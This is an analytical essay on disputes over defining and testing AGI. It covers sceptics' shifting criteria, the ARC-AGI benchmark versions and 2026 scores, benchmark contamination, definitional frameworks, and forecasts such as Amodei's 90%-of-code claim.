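Much of the apparent moving of goalposts comes from different people applying different tests. In the week after Astra's launch, ARC Prize declined to call the model AGI because its own games cover too few skills. Marcus wanted proof that the ability was robust. Toby Walsh told Information Age that there would probably never be a single test for something called general, while Rebecca Johnson, in the same article, thought no definition was stable enough to judge by. None of the four had changed their own requirements, though an enthusiast reading them in turn might well feel that the requirements changed with every answer.

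There is also a selection effect. People who accept that a machine has passed their test stop being sceptics. Vitor conceded his bet, and Hofstadter came to fear the machines he had once mocked. The remaining sceptics are those whose tests are still unmet, so the group will appear to demand more each year even if no individual does.

The drawback of Walsh's position is that a sceptic who names no test can't be shown to be wrong, even though he also can't be caught changing the test. Marcus has written his tests down, which has exposed him to far more criticism. His 2022 list may be the clearest way to check whether he moves the goalposts, because four of its five tasks need no robot and AI has made large advances on all four. If a single system does three of them by 2029 and Marcus still denies that it is general, it will be fair to say he has moved the goalposts.

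| Sceptic | Original position | Offered as | What machines did | What the sceptic then said | Moved the goalposts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus | Counting out moves won't produce masterly chess | A prediction, not a criterion | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 | Chess is a closed world, unlike everyday life | No, but the prediction failed |
| Hofstadter | Only a general intelligence could beat everyone at chess | Sufficient | Deep Blue won without general intelligence | Chess doesn't require thought | He dropped the criterion and admitted his mistake |
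| Kapor | No machine will pass a long Turing test by 2029 | Terms of a bet | GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version in 2025 | The 2002 terms still apply | No |
| LeCun | Text can't teach a model that objects move with a table | A prediction, not a criterion | Language models learned it within a year | Text alone still won't lead to human-level AI | No, but the prediction failed |
| Vitor | Image models won't get three of five prompts right by June 2025 | Terms of a bet | GPT-4o did so in 2025 | Conceded | No |
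| Marcus, 2022 | AI won't do three of five tasks in 2029 | Necessary, and enough to win the bet | Four tasks disputed, cooking not met | One system must do all three | He tightened the terms slightly in 2024 |
| Marcus, 2024 | AI won't do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | Strong evidence for AGI | One met, seven disputed, two not met | None met, as of early September 2026 | No, unless he treats the tasks as necessary |

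## When is it fair to change the test?

Hofstadter gave up his chess criterion because Deep Blue had shown that it was wrong. People who revise their test for AGI often give a similar reason, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel defended the practice in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He wrote that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 model in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. Gemini 3 was already on sale when he wrote this, and it had not done so.

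### When a pass changes less than expected

According to Patel, researchers had overcome most of what he once saw as the obstacles to AGI, including reasoning and few-shot learning (picking up a task from a few examples). Yet AGI, which he now describes as AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, had clearly not arrived. He concluded that intelligence and work involve more than he had realised, and that his old definition had been too narrow.

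Patel illustrates what was missing with a conversation at dinner. A biologist said that her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and they could easily train a model for it. Patel argues that nobody has to build a training programme for the biologist, because she can learn the task on the job and then learn a slightly different version in the next laboratory. He thinks most jobs consist of many small tasks like this, which change from day to day.

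Patel's argument starts from three statements that cannot all be true:

- A system that passes the test is AGI.
- AGI would quickly transform the economy.
- A system has passed the test, and the economy looks much the same.

Patel rejects the first. Someone who thinks AGI is here could reject the second by arguing that companies take years to adopt new technology, an explanation Patel calls "cope". He argues that companies hire people all the time, and that a machine with human abilities would be easier to take on than a stranger because it could read the company's files in minutes. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he estimates that developers' revenue was about ten thousand times too small.

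The gap has narrowed since then. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 ran at about $67 billion a year. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion a year, Anthropic alone takes in about $1 for every $450 they earn.

Another of Patel's observations weakens the economic test. He says the best people contribute a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work, so comparing a model with the median person overestimates what it can earn. By that reasoning, a machine could match the median person at every mental task and still not earn trillions. The lack of trillions in earnings is therefore good evidence against AGI if the standard is top professionals, but much weaker evidence if it is a typical adult.

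### How a benchmark wears out

A benchmark can also stop measuring ability accurately because developers train for it. Suppose a driving examiner always uses the same route, and driving schools start teaching only that route. More learners will pass without becoming better drivers, so it would be fair for the examiner to choose a new route. The problem with the old route is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

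AI developers have good reason to aim at well-known benchmarks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) notes that four leading developers reported ARC-AGI scores when they described their models in 2025. Patel quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who attributes part of the progress on benchmarks to the billions of dollars that developers pay experts to write questions and example answers for the abilities the benchmarks test.

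Keeping the questions secret only partly solves the problem. ARC Prize kept its official puzzles private and made each one different so that models couldn't memorise the answers. But *ARC-AGI-3* explains how a developer could train a model for the test without seeing the secret puzzles. The model invents puzzles in the style of the public ones and tries to solve them. A program checks the solutions, which is easy because each puzzle has an exact answer. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions, then repeats the process. After millions of puzzles, the model will have practised something close to most of the secret ones.

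ARC Prize believes that something like this happened to the first two versions of its test, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The puzzles represent colours as numbers, and the model correctly wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, although the prompt hadn't mentioned ARC-AGI or explained the colour code. The model had probably seen ARC data in training, which is unsurprising because many of the puzzles are public. The evidence doesn't show how much this exposure raised its score.

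Training for a test can also teach the real skill, much as children learn arithmetic by practising sums. Researchers can check whether it has by setting different problems that need the same ability. Leading models took about a year to approach human level on the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, yet none scored above 0.5% on the games in ARC-AGI-3 when it came out in March 2026. Their skill at puzzles evidently carried over badly to games, although the games also required exploration.

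### The three versions of ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a useful case because the same organisation has replaced its test twice, both times after AI had made progress on the old one.

| Version | What the player has to do | Leading AI at launch | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids | About 5% | 75.7% to 87.5% for OpenAI's o3, depending on computing power (2024) |
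| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Solve similar puzzles with several interacting rules | About 4% | 91.25% for the winning contest entry (December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Learn small games without instructions | 0.5% | 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra in the more favourable harness (September 2026) |

When ARC Prize (2025) launched the second version, it removed every puzzle that entrants had solved in a 2020 contest. The winner of that contest had scored about 20% with a program that searched through combinations of handwritten operations, but the puzzles were not meant to test this kind of search. ARC Prize also added the kinds of puzzles that the new reasoning models got wrong, such as those in which a symbol had a meaning beyond its shape.

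The second version's private puzzles still resembled the public ones, which was a weakness. For the third version, ARC Prize switched from puzzles to games to test whether a system can explore and choose its own goals. It also deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones.

ARC Prize kept running the contest for the second version after the games came out. Four teams scored above 85% in the results it released on 4 December 2026, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The previous year's winner had scored 24%.

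These changes would move the goalposts if ARC Prize had said that passing one version would prove AGI, but it presented the third version from the start as only a necessary criterion. François Chollet reasoned, according to The Decoder, that a true AGI would eventually solve the games because ordinary people can. In 2025 ARC Prize also gave a sufficient criterion, saying that AGI will have arrived when nobody can find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. New versions are part of the search for such tasks, so releasing them is consistent with what ARC Prize had said.

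*Summits and Goalposts*, an essay written before Astra's launch, defends the ARC series with an idea from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. When a theory runs into trouble, its supporters can change it so that it makes new predictions, or patch it to explain away the problem. When astronomers noticed that Uranus was off course, they proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it should be, and Neptune was there. Ancient astronomers kept adding circles to their model of the planets, which fitted the old observations but predicted nothing new. In the essay's view, ARC-AGI is more like the search for Neptune, because each version sets out in advance what a machine would have to do.

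That comparison is fair. ARC Prize even admitted, after testing Astra, that its own prediction about AI's efficiency at the games had been wrong.

However, a new version is likely to start with low scores no matter how capable AI has become, because the designers look for things that current models can't do. How long each version lasts is more informative. The first lasted about five years and the second about one, while Astra nearly solved the third in a little over five months.

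ARC Prize's sufficient criterion also doesn't specify how long people must search before concluding that no suitable tasks are left. The next version of the test may not fit the criterion. After Astra's result, ARC Prize said it was exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Very few people can build a better AI model, so if ARC Prize used such a test to deny that a system was AGI, it would be dropping its own rule that the tasks should be easy for people.

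### The case against revising

If the test keeps changing, no one may ever be able to conclude that AGI has arrived. Aguilera Briones writes that "a definition that cannot be failed cannot be passed". A sceptic whose view no result could change has the same problem, since we can learn nothing about machines from that view.

Patel comes close to this position. He considers continual learning (learning on the job and retaining it) the main missing ability, and expects significant progress on it by 2030. But he also expects to say then that AGI still needs "X, Y, and Z". If he already doubts that continual learning will be enough, he should not be surprised when it isn't. His view is still testable, because he would have to concede if AI could do 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

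Critics also complain that sceptics hold machines to standards they don't apply to people. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) put "Humans score 100%" next to a score of 0.26% for leading AI, although many individual testers failed to finish games. Similarly, each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle was solved by at least two people, but the average tester scored only 60%, too low to win the grand prize, which required 85%.

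In early 2026, researchers Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California, San Diego, argued in Nature that AI had already reached human-level intelligence. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they define general intelligence as strong performance across many domains and reject requirements that no individual person meets, such as perfect reliability or mastery of every subject. Chen summarized their view of large language models (LLMs) by saying that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

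The four don't rely on a single test. They consider three levels of evidence, in the way that people judge one another:

- conversation and basic literacy
- olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning
- revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people make.

They concluded that leading models had reached the first two levels. AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem has since provided strong evidence of the third, at least in mathematics.

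They also answer several common objections. When critics say that models make things up, they reply that people have false memories. They answer the objection that models have no bodies with the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who could barely move but whose intelligence nobody doubted. They also reject Patel's kind of economic test, because they regard profit as a possible result of intelligence and not part of what it is.

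The best argument for changing a test after a machine passes it is that the same evidence can support different conclusions about people and machines. Someone who wins an olympiad medal can almost certainly remember yesterday's conversation, but a machine that performs as well needs a separate memory test. *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories.

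Even this reply has limits. Some people with severe amnesia can't form new memories but still reason normally, and we don't say that they lack general intelligence. Yet most of them would struggle in an ordinary job, which matters if AGI means being able to do people's work. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the Nature argument conflates "general intelligence" with "AGI". A model could have general intelligence without being AGI as OpenAI's Charter defines it, because the Charter also requires autonomy and economic performance.

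In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, raise the opposite objection, that people aren't general either. They argue that even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, plays poorly compared with a computer. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis responded that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time and memory.

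They may be right about the word "general", but that doesn't settle whether a machine can match people. Their alternative goal is AI that can learn to exceed humans at any important human task. That may be a better goal for researchers, but it is harder to reach than human-level intelligence. A sceptic who used it to deny that a machine had reached human level would be changing the question.

Shane Legg points out that some proposed bars for AGI would exclude most humans. The ten tasks in Marcus and Brundage's bet would exclude most people if Marcus treated them as a minimum. A high bar can still be useful for other purposes. Passing a very hard test can be strong evidence of AGI even if failing it proves little, and a company that wants to replace its lawyers has good reason to compare a model with lawyers instead of typical adults. But neither reason justifies saying that a machine falls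 short of human intelligence because it fails at tasks most humans can't do.

### Fixing the criteria in advance

One way to avoid these disputes is to agree on the criteria before the results come in. *A Definition of AGI* does this with a score out of 100. It divides intelligence into ten domains worth ten points each, and each domain into narrower abilities. In mathematics, for example, arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus are worth two points each.

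| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately and fluently | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
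| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total can mislead. A system could score 90 while being unable to store any long-term memories, which would greatly limit its usefulness. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a different measure because the score is an arithmetic mean, which lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. If we multiplied the ten scores and took the tenth root instead of averaging them, GPT-5 would score zero.

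The definition describes the tasks but doesn't set the exact questions, and raters can use the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train for the questions. But it also means two raters can give the same model different scores, and a hostile rater could choose harder questions after seeing a result.

A perfect score is also a higher bar than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that it represents mastery of all the areas tested, not just a degree. Most graduates would probably fall short, so Legg's objection applies here too.

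Hendrycks and colleagues predicted in October 2025 that no system was likely to score 100 within a year. This prediction is hard to check because they do not appear to have published scores for newer models. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, a paper from November 2026, still used their original table. A model that forgets everything when a session ends would lose all ten points for long-term storage, so it could score at most 90.

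Google DeepMind's 2026 proposal, by Burnell and colleagues, would score unlike abilities separately instead of adding them up. AI systems and people would do the same secret tasks under the same conditions, and an independent organisation would check the tasks. The resulting profile would show what percentage of people a system outperforms in each of the ten faculties.

Burnell and colleagues don't say which profile would count as AGI. One possible standard is that a system must score above the human median in all ten faculties, but most people wouldn't meet that standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,024 would meet it. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share would be higher, but still less than half.

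Burnell and colleagues also found large gaps in the tests the proposal needs for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking), and announced a public contest to create some of the missing ones. They recommend testing a system together with its built-in tools, because that is how people use it. They concede that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on its harness, which is like saying a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

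Aguilera Briones proposes a framework for judging definitions of AGI instead of a new definition. It rates each definition as low, partial or high on five points: whether it is testable, requires breadth, is clear about autonomy, names a comparison group and stays stable over time. A separate audit covers who wrote the definition, who profits from it, who decides whether a system meets it, who can challenge that decision and who can change the definition.

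The framework's rules for revision are its most useful part here. Whoever sets a threshold should do so before seeing the results and declare any later change. A new threshold should apply only to future results, and people should still be able to interpret earlier results. ARC-AGI's numbered versions largely follow these rules.

The framework does not choose a definition, and no institution is responsible for enforcing it. Aguilera Briones also accepts that different purposes may need different definitions. A regulator worried about dangerous AI might sensibly choose a threshold that sometimes triggers too early, while a court deciding whether a company had met a contract's terms would want to avoid false positives.

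### Questions for judging a revision

Five questions help to distinguish a fair revision from an evasion:

1. What was wrong with the old test, apart from its giving an unwelcome result?
2. Does the new test measure the same thing?
3. What result on the new test would count against the person who proposed it?
4. If the claim is about human-level intelligence, could ordinary people pass?
5. Did the person announce the change and leave the earlier results on record?

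OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed in 2023 to tie AGI to about $100 billion in profits. They had a good reason to replace the definition in OpenAI's Charter, because profit is much easier to check in a contract dispute.

The new definition measures profit instead of intelligence. No ordinary person could meet it, and the companies did not announce it. It was therefore a poor revision of what AGI means, though reasonable as a contract term. OpenAI was not evading a result, since no system was close to meeting either definition. The change would have been an evasion if OpenAI had later cited its profits as proof that it had built AGI as the Charter defines it.

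Patel's revision is better. He explained that his old definition had overlooked how workers keep learning on the job, said openly that he had changed his mind, and gave a figure that could prove him wrong. The weak point is the comparison with people, because nobody could do 95% of knowledge-work jobs. His standard is fair for judging whether AI can replace knowledge workers as a group, but not for denying that a machine is as intelligent as a typical person. If AI reaches 95% and he then asks for 99%, he will have moved the goalposts.

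## Why does each side switch between today's systems and future ones?

In arguments about AGI, one person often applies a test to the models on sale while the other is thinking of the models they expect in 2030. Even a fair test can't settle such an argument. One that began in December 2024 is unusually easy to follow because the participants wrote at length and answered each other within days.

### The argument over Casey Newton's essay

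The dispute started with *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, a Platformer article by the technology journalist Casey Newton. He divided AI's critics into those who think it "is fake and sucks" and those who think it is real and dangerous, and sided with the second group.

Newton reasoned from today's AI to future AI as enthusiasts do, though he was not quite one himself, since he wrote that nobody knew whether language models would lead to superintelligence. He listed things AI had done that year, such as helping a bank halve its customers' losses to scams and piecing together fragments of the epic of Gilgamesh. He was adding one or two such stories a week to his file, and he concluded that AI would transform human life, perhaps radically.

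Newton accused the critics of focusing on the "floor" of AI's abilities while developers raised the ceiling. Gary Marcus had published questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong, and GPT-4 got them all right. Newton also quoted Scott Alexander's 2022 complaint that whenever a bigger model does a task that critics said required true intelligence, they find a slightly less trivial one.

Marcus told Newton that newer models often got his published examples right but missed slight variations on them. Of the rapid progress so far, he said that "babies double in size every month or two until they don't". The next day, in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, he added that his and Ernest Davis's criticisms covered whole kinds of reasoning, such as reasoning about causes or physical objects, and that nobody had robustly solved any of these kinds.

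Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, joined in a few days later with *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*. He admitted that sceptics can sound as if they are always retreating, from "it can't do images" to "it can't do video", but he thought enthusiasts had an equally poor record. Enthusiasts had said that hallucinations would soon disappear and that GPT-5 would be out by summer 2024.

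Karpf's main worry was that people buy faulty technology because they expect it to improve. His example was ShotSpotter, a system of microphones supposed to tell police where a gun has gone off. In 2012 The New York Times described it as part of a wave of advances in policing and reported on the privacy concerns. In 2024 the paper reported on an audit that found it wasted New York officers' time. Cities had spent millions on the system believing it would get better.

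Newton's two camps were too crude, as several people told him. Willison (2024) links to a reply by Benjamin Riley, who counted at least nine groups of sceptics. Marcus did not fit the first camp. He wrote that AGI will come, "just not soon", and that a system can be dangerous because it is unreliable.

### How each side changes the subject

Enthusiasts often answer complaints about today's systems by pointing to the next model. In 2024, Sam Altman told students at Stanford University that GPT-4 was the dumbest model they would ever have to use again. His remark is hard to argue with because he had already conceded the faults a critic would mention. Enthusiasts also treat what today's systems can do as a sample of what is coming, as Newton did with his list.

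Sceptics do the reverse when they answer a forecast about future systems by pointing to a fault in today's. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Eryk Salvaggio (2025), an artist who looks for glitches in AI, described going to a conference where people expected AGI in six to ten years. He replied from experience that the machine is "fragile, not robust". When a model does something impressive, sceptics can point to what it still lacks, as Marcus did when GPT-4 answered his old questions.

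Pointing to what a system lacks is often the right reply to a claim that it is AGI. When Mike Knoop of ARC Prize declined to call GPT-6 Astra AGI, both the claim and his answer were about an existing model. The argument goes wrong when someone uses evidence about today's systems to settle a claim about future ones, or the reverse, without explaining why the evidence should carry over.

Salvaggio argued that the case for AGI rested on "faith in scaling laws" and personal anecdotes, and that many apparent improvements came from better presentation instead of better reasoning. Presentation can't explain the mathematical proofs of 2026, because a computer can check them. His second argument, about today's chatbots, was stronger. People who hear that these chatbots are a few years from superhuman intelligence may trust them with work they can't yet do reliably.

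### When a trend supports a forecast

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, gave a talk in spring 2025 about why AI news seems so contradictory. Her *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* uses the example of METR's chart of the length of software tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. That length was then doubling about every seven months.

Some people extend the trend in task length and expect AI to do month-long tasks by 2030. METR put GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, and a working month of 167 hours is about 73 times as long. Reaching it takes just over six doublings. At about seven months each, that is about 43 months, so the trend reaches a month in early 2029.

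Other people look at the same chart and see a model that fails half the time on isolated software problems. How much worse it would look at a stricter standard depends on how models fail. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each minute of a task. Then:

chance of success = 0.5^(length of task ÷ length at which it succeeds half the time)

By this formula, GPT-5 would succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about 21 minutes, and 99% of the time on tasks of two minutes. An employer who needs 99% reliability has good reason to be unimpressed. But if the trend continues, the task length at 99% reliability will also double every seven months. It would reach a month in late 2032, about three and a half years after the length at 50% reliability, so the two readings of the chart are much closer than they sound.

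All of this assumes that the trend will continue, which a chart of past progress can't show. Toner gave several reasons to think it might. Progress over the previous 10 to 15 years had come from many small and medium-sized improvements, so continuing it did not require another great breakthrough. Researchers at the leading companies also thought they had several new methods that would improve with more computing power, including training models to reason. And as more people use AI, developers get more data to train on.

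She also gave reasons for doubt. Models still made things up and rarely detected their own errors. They could learn during training or from the context they were given, but had no good way to build up experience over months in a job. The first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate text, was also becoming very expensive for what it added.

Marcus had predicted that this kind of scaling would bring diminishing returns, and Karpf said he had been right when OpenAI turned to reasoning models. By Toner's account, Marcus was at least partly right. But AI can keep improving through other methods. In December 2024, on the same day that The Wall Street Journal reported OpenAI's difficulties with scaling, the company announced o3, a reasoning model that did far better than its predecessors on ARC-AGI. Someone who had correctly predicted the difficulties could still have been badly wrong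 about what AI would be able to do a year later.

### When a fault counts against a forecast

A fault in today's systems is evidence about future ones only if there is reason to expect it to last. Developers might have tried for years to fix it and made little progress, as with ShotSpotter, or there might be an explanation of why the current design can't do better.

Hallucination can reasonably be called a lasting problem. Toner listed it among the unsolved faults in 2025, and Astra still made things up often in Artificial Analysis's tests in September 2026, though much less often than its predecessor. A single wrong answer to a riddle is much weaker evidence of a lasting flaw, since the next model may well get it right.

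Marcus is correct that fixing an example is different from fixing a class of errors. Researchers can test which has happened by writing new examples of the same kind after the model is finished. If the model fails those too, his complaint stands. If it passes, a sceptic needs a new reason to think the fault is still there.

Explanations can be wrong too, even when they come from careful study. In spring 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 attempts at the benchmark's unfamiliar games by models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both models scored below 1%, and the records suggested three causes:

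- They noticed what an action did but didn't work out what it was for.
- They mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout.
- They completed a level without understanding it, then carried the wrong idea into the next one.

In one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves while playing as if a click teleported its character. It then failed the second level, which required pushing objects and matching shapes.

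The faults were real but specific to the earlier models, though a reader could easily have concluded that language models in general can't form an accurate picture of an unfamiliar world. About four months later, Astra was writing compact and mostly accurate rules for each game as it played.

### ARC-AGI-3 from March to November 2026

The scores rose so quickly that a statement about "AI" and these games could be outdated within weeks. They also depended heavily on whether the harness kept the model's private reasoning between moves. The Provider Adapter keeps it, but ARC Prize's standard harness doesn't.

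| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | No score |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | No score |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | No score |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | No score |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

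The March figure comes from Buntz's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (2026), the second July figure from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the later standard scores from Faisal. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores without naming the harness, but Faisal reports that the highest standard score was Fable 5.2's 81.2%, so any higher score on the list must come from the adapter. That includes the 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which brings the number of models above 97% to five.

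Enthusiasts and sceptics can both make true claims about AI's scores by talking about different systems. An enthusiast can say that AI went from almost nothing to a perfect score in eight months, while a sceptic can answer that no model has passed 82% under the conditions ARC Prize set at the start.

Even a single score could support both sides. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto called Sol's July result "scandalously bad and scandalously good". It was bad for a model that could do advanced mathematics, but good because it was about 18 times the score of OpenAI's previous model.

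In July, existing models could also be made to do far better. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called Schema, which has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens, and use it to plan. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the standard harness and 95.4% with Schema. The second figure is slightly inflated because the team reran Sol on games where it had scored below 80 and kept the better result, but the reruns can't explain most of the gap.

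Schema's score shows that Sol could carry out the method that ARC Prize had found missing in the spring, but not that Sol would have thought of it alone, because Schema supplied it. Anyone who took 13.3% as the limit for language models of that generation was therefore wrong even at the time.

The scores showed no sign of the coming rise in May, when GPT-5.5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.6 had in March. The benchmark's history gave better grounds for forecasting it. AI had eventually caught up with both earlier versions, and had done so faster the second time. That was a reason to expect high scores at some point, but not much reason to expect them in September.

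The final scores are also limited as evidence. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* A person who learns unfamiliar games faster than almost anyone would probably pick up office work quickly, but making the same inference about these models still requires separate evidence.

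### Ninety percent of the code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. That put the 90% deadline between June and September 2025, but he didn't say whose code he meant.

One product was already close to the forecast level. That spring, Toner cited the lead engineer of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as saying that Claude had written about 80% of its code. The shares were much lower at other companies. In April 2025, Sundar Pichai said that well over 30% of Google's new code involved AI suggestions, and Satya Nadella put Microsoft's share at 20% to 30%. Figures like these would have had to roughly triple in five months for the forecast to hold across the industry, and no published count suggests that they did.

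Amodei defended the forecast that October, saying it had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. Anthropic's later figures suggest that even this claim was generous. In June 2026 the company said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it adopted. In a securities filing that October, it said Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September, as Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. The figures may count different things, since a company doesn't keep everything a model writes.

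Amodei's forecast was wrong about code in general, but it would have been right if he had limited it to Anthropic's code and set the deadline at September 2026. Enthusiasts can fairly say that he saw where programming was going and was about a year early, while sceptics can fairly say that the forecast missed its deadline and that a company which makes a coding model is the most favourable place to test it.

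Karpf noticed in 2024 that people tend to forgive optimists for getting the date wrong. He proposed that the more money and power forecasters have, the less leeway they should get when a forecast is wrong or late. By that rule Amodei gets little leeway, because he runs a company that was raising billions of dollars.

The size of the error also matters more for some decisions than others. A software firm that stopped hiring in March 2025 because it expected to need almost no programmers by autumn would have made an expensive mistake, but a university planning a four-year computing degree would have done better to believe Amodei than to ignore him.

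The 90% figure is also easy to misread, because it shows that Claude writes an enormous amount of code but not how much of the engineers' old work it has taken over. Anthropic said in the filing that its engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If an engineer now wrote by hand as much code per day as they contributed in 2024, that code would make up only about 2% of their total. Claude's share could therefore pass 90% without anyone writing less than before.

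### A normal technology, or AGI by 2027

Toner gave her talk a month after two long publications reached opposite conclusions from much the same evidence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argued that AI would change the economy over decades, as earlier inventions such as electricity did. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, described AGI arriving by 2027 and superintelligence soon after.

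Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise the faults of today's systems because organisations can only adopt a technology as fast as they learn to use it safely. If a model is right 90% of the time, a hospital still has to work out what to do about the other 10%. The *AI 2027* scenario gives more weight to what AI can already do in programming, on the view that AI that can program can help to build better AI, so today's faults may not last long enough to matter.

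One of the main disputes is therefore how much AI can speed up AI research. Toner gave some early figures from 2025. Google had used a system built on its Gemini models to make training a Gemini model about 1% faster. In informal conversations, junior engineers told the researcher Ajeya Cotra that AI made them 10% to 150% more productive, while senior engineers said 2% to 30%. Checking the AI's work used up part of the time it saved.

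Faster coding alone can't produce the explosion that *AI 2027* describes. If a researcher spends 40% of the week writing code and AI reduces that to nothing, the other 60% remains, so research goes about 1.7 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to remove 90% of the total time, including time spent choosing experiments and waiting for results.

This is why Anthropic's figure is compatible with both views. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that Claude writes nearly all the company's code and point to everything else that slows research down. The other side can reply that AI will soon choose the experiments too. A better test would be whether the time between comparable advances shrinks sharply as AI takes on more of the research.

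### Why people keep doing it

The two sides are often answering different questions. Karpf was thinking of buyers. A hospital needs to know how often today's software makes mistakes before it replaces its radiologists, and a forecast for 2030 doesn't help with that. Newton was thinking of the harm that later systems might do, so he considered a list of this year's mistakes irrelevant. Each could have accepted most of what the other said about his own question.

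The two sides also have different experience of the tools. Newton noticed that critics who worked in AI were much more likely to take its dangers seriously than those who wrote about it from outside. An artist looking for glitches will find them, while an engineer who gives Claude programming jobs all day will mostly see it succeed. In July 2026 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, yet OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* mentions that it had beaten Pokémon FireRed and a card game released after its training data ended. Someone who had watched it play those games would have had a very different idea of what it could do with an unfamiliar game than someone who had seen only the score.

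Some people have a financial reason to talk about future systems. Karpf calls forecasts like Altman's "load-bearing" because they bring in the investment his company needs to keep building. A seller whose product has faults would also rather talk about the next one. Sceptics have a smaller incentive to focus on today's systems, since pointing out a famous chatbot's latest mistake is an easy way to get attention.

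Forecasts without dates let the argument continue indefinitely, even if neither side is dishonest. Newton wrote that AI would transform human life but gave no year. Marcus says that AGI will come, but not soon. If a model disappoints, as GPT-5 did in 2025, Newton can say that the transformation is still coming. If a model does better than expected, Marcus can say that the period he meant by "not soon" hasn't ended.

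### Naming the system, the task and the date

Much of the quarrel disappears once people say which system they mean, what it is supposed to do, and when. Some of the claims in dispute then turn out to be compatible:

| Claim | System and task | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can't learn unfamiliar games | GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | May 2026 | True, at 0.4% |
| AI has mastered unfamiliar games | GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | November 2026 | True of these games, at 100% |
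| AI writes 90% of code | All AI tools, all new code | September 2025 | Almost certainly false |
| AI writes 90% of code | Claude, Anthropic's code | September 2026 | True |
| AI can replace office staff | Six leading models on Epoch AI's own tasks | November 2026 | Not to Epoch AI's standard |

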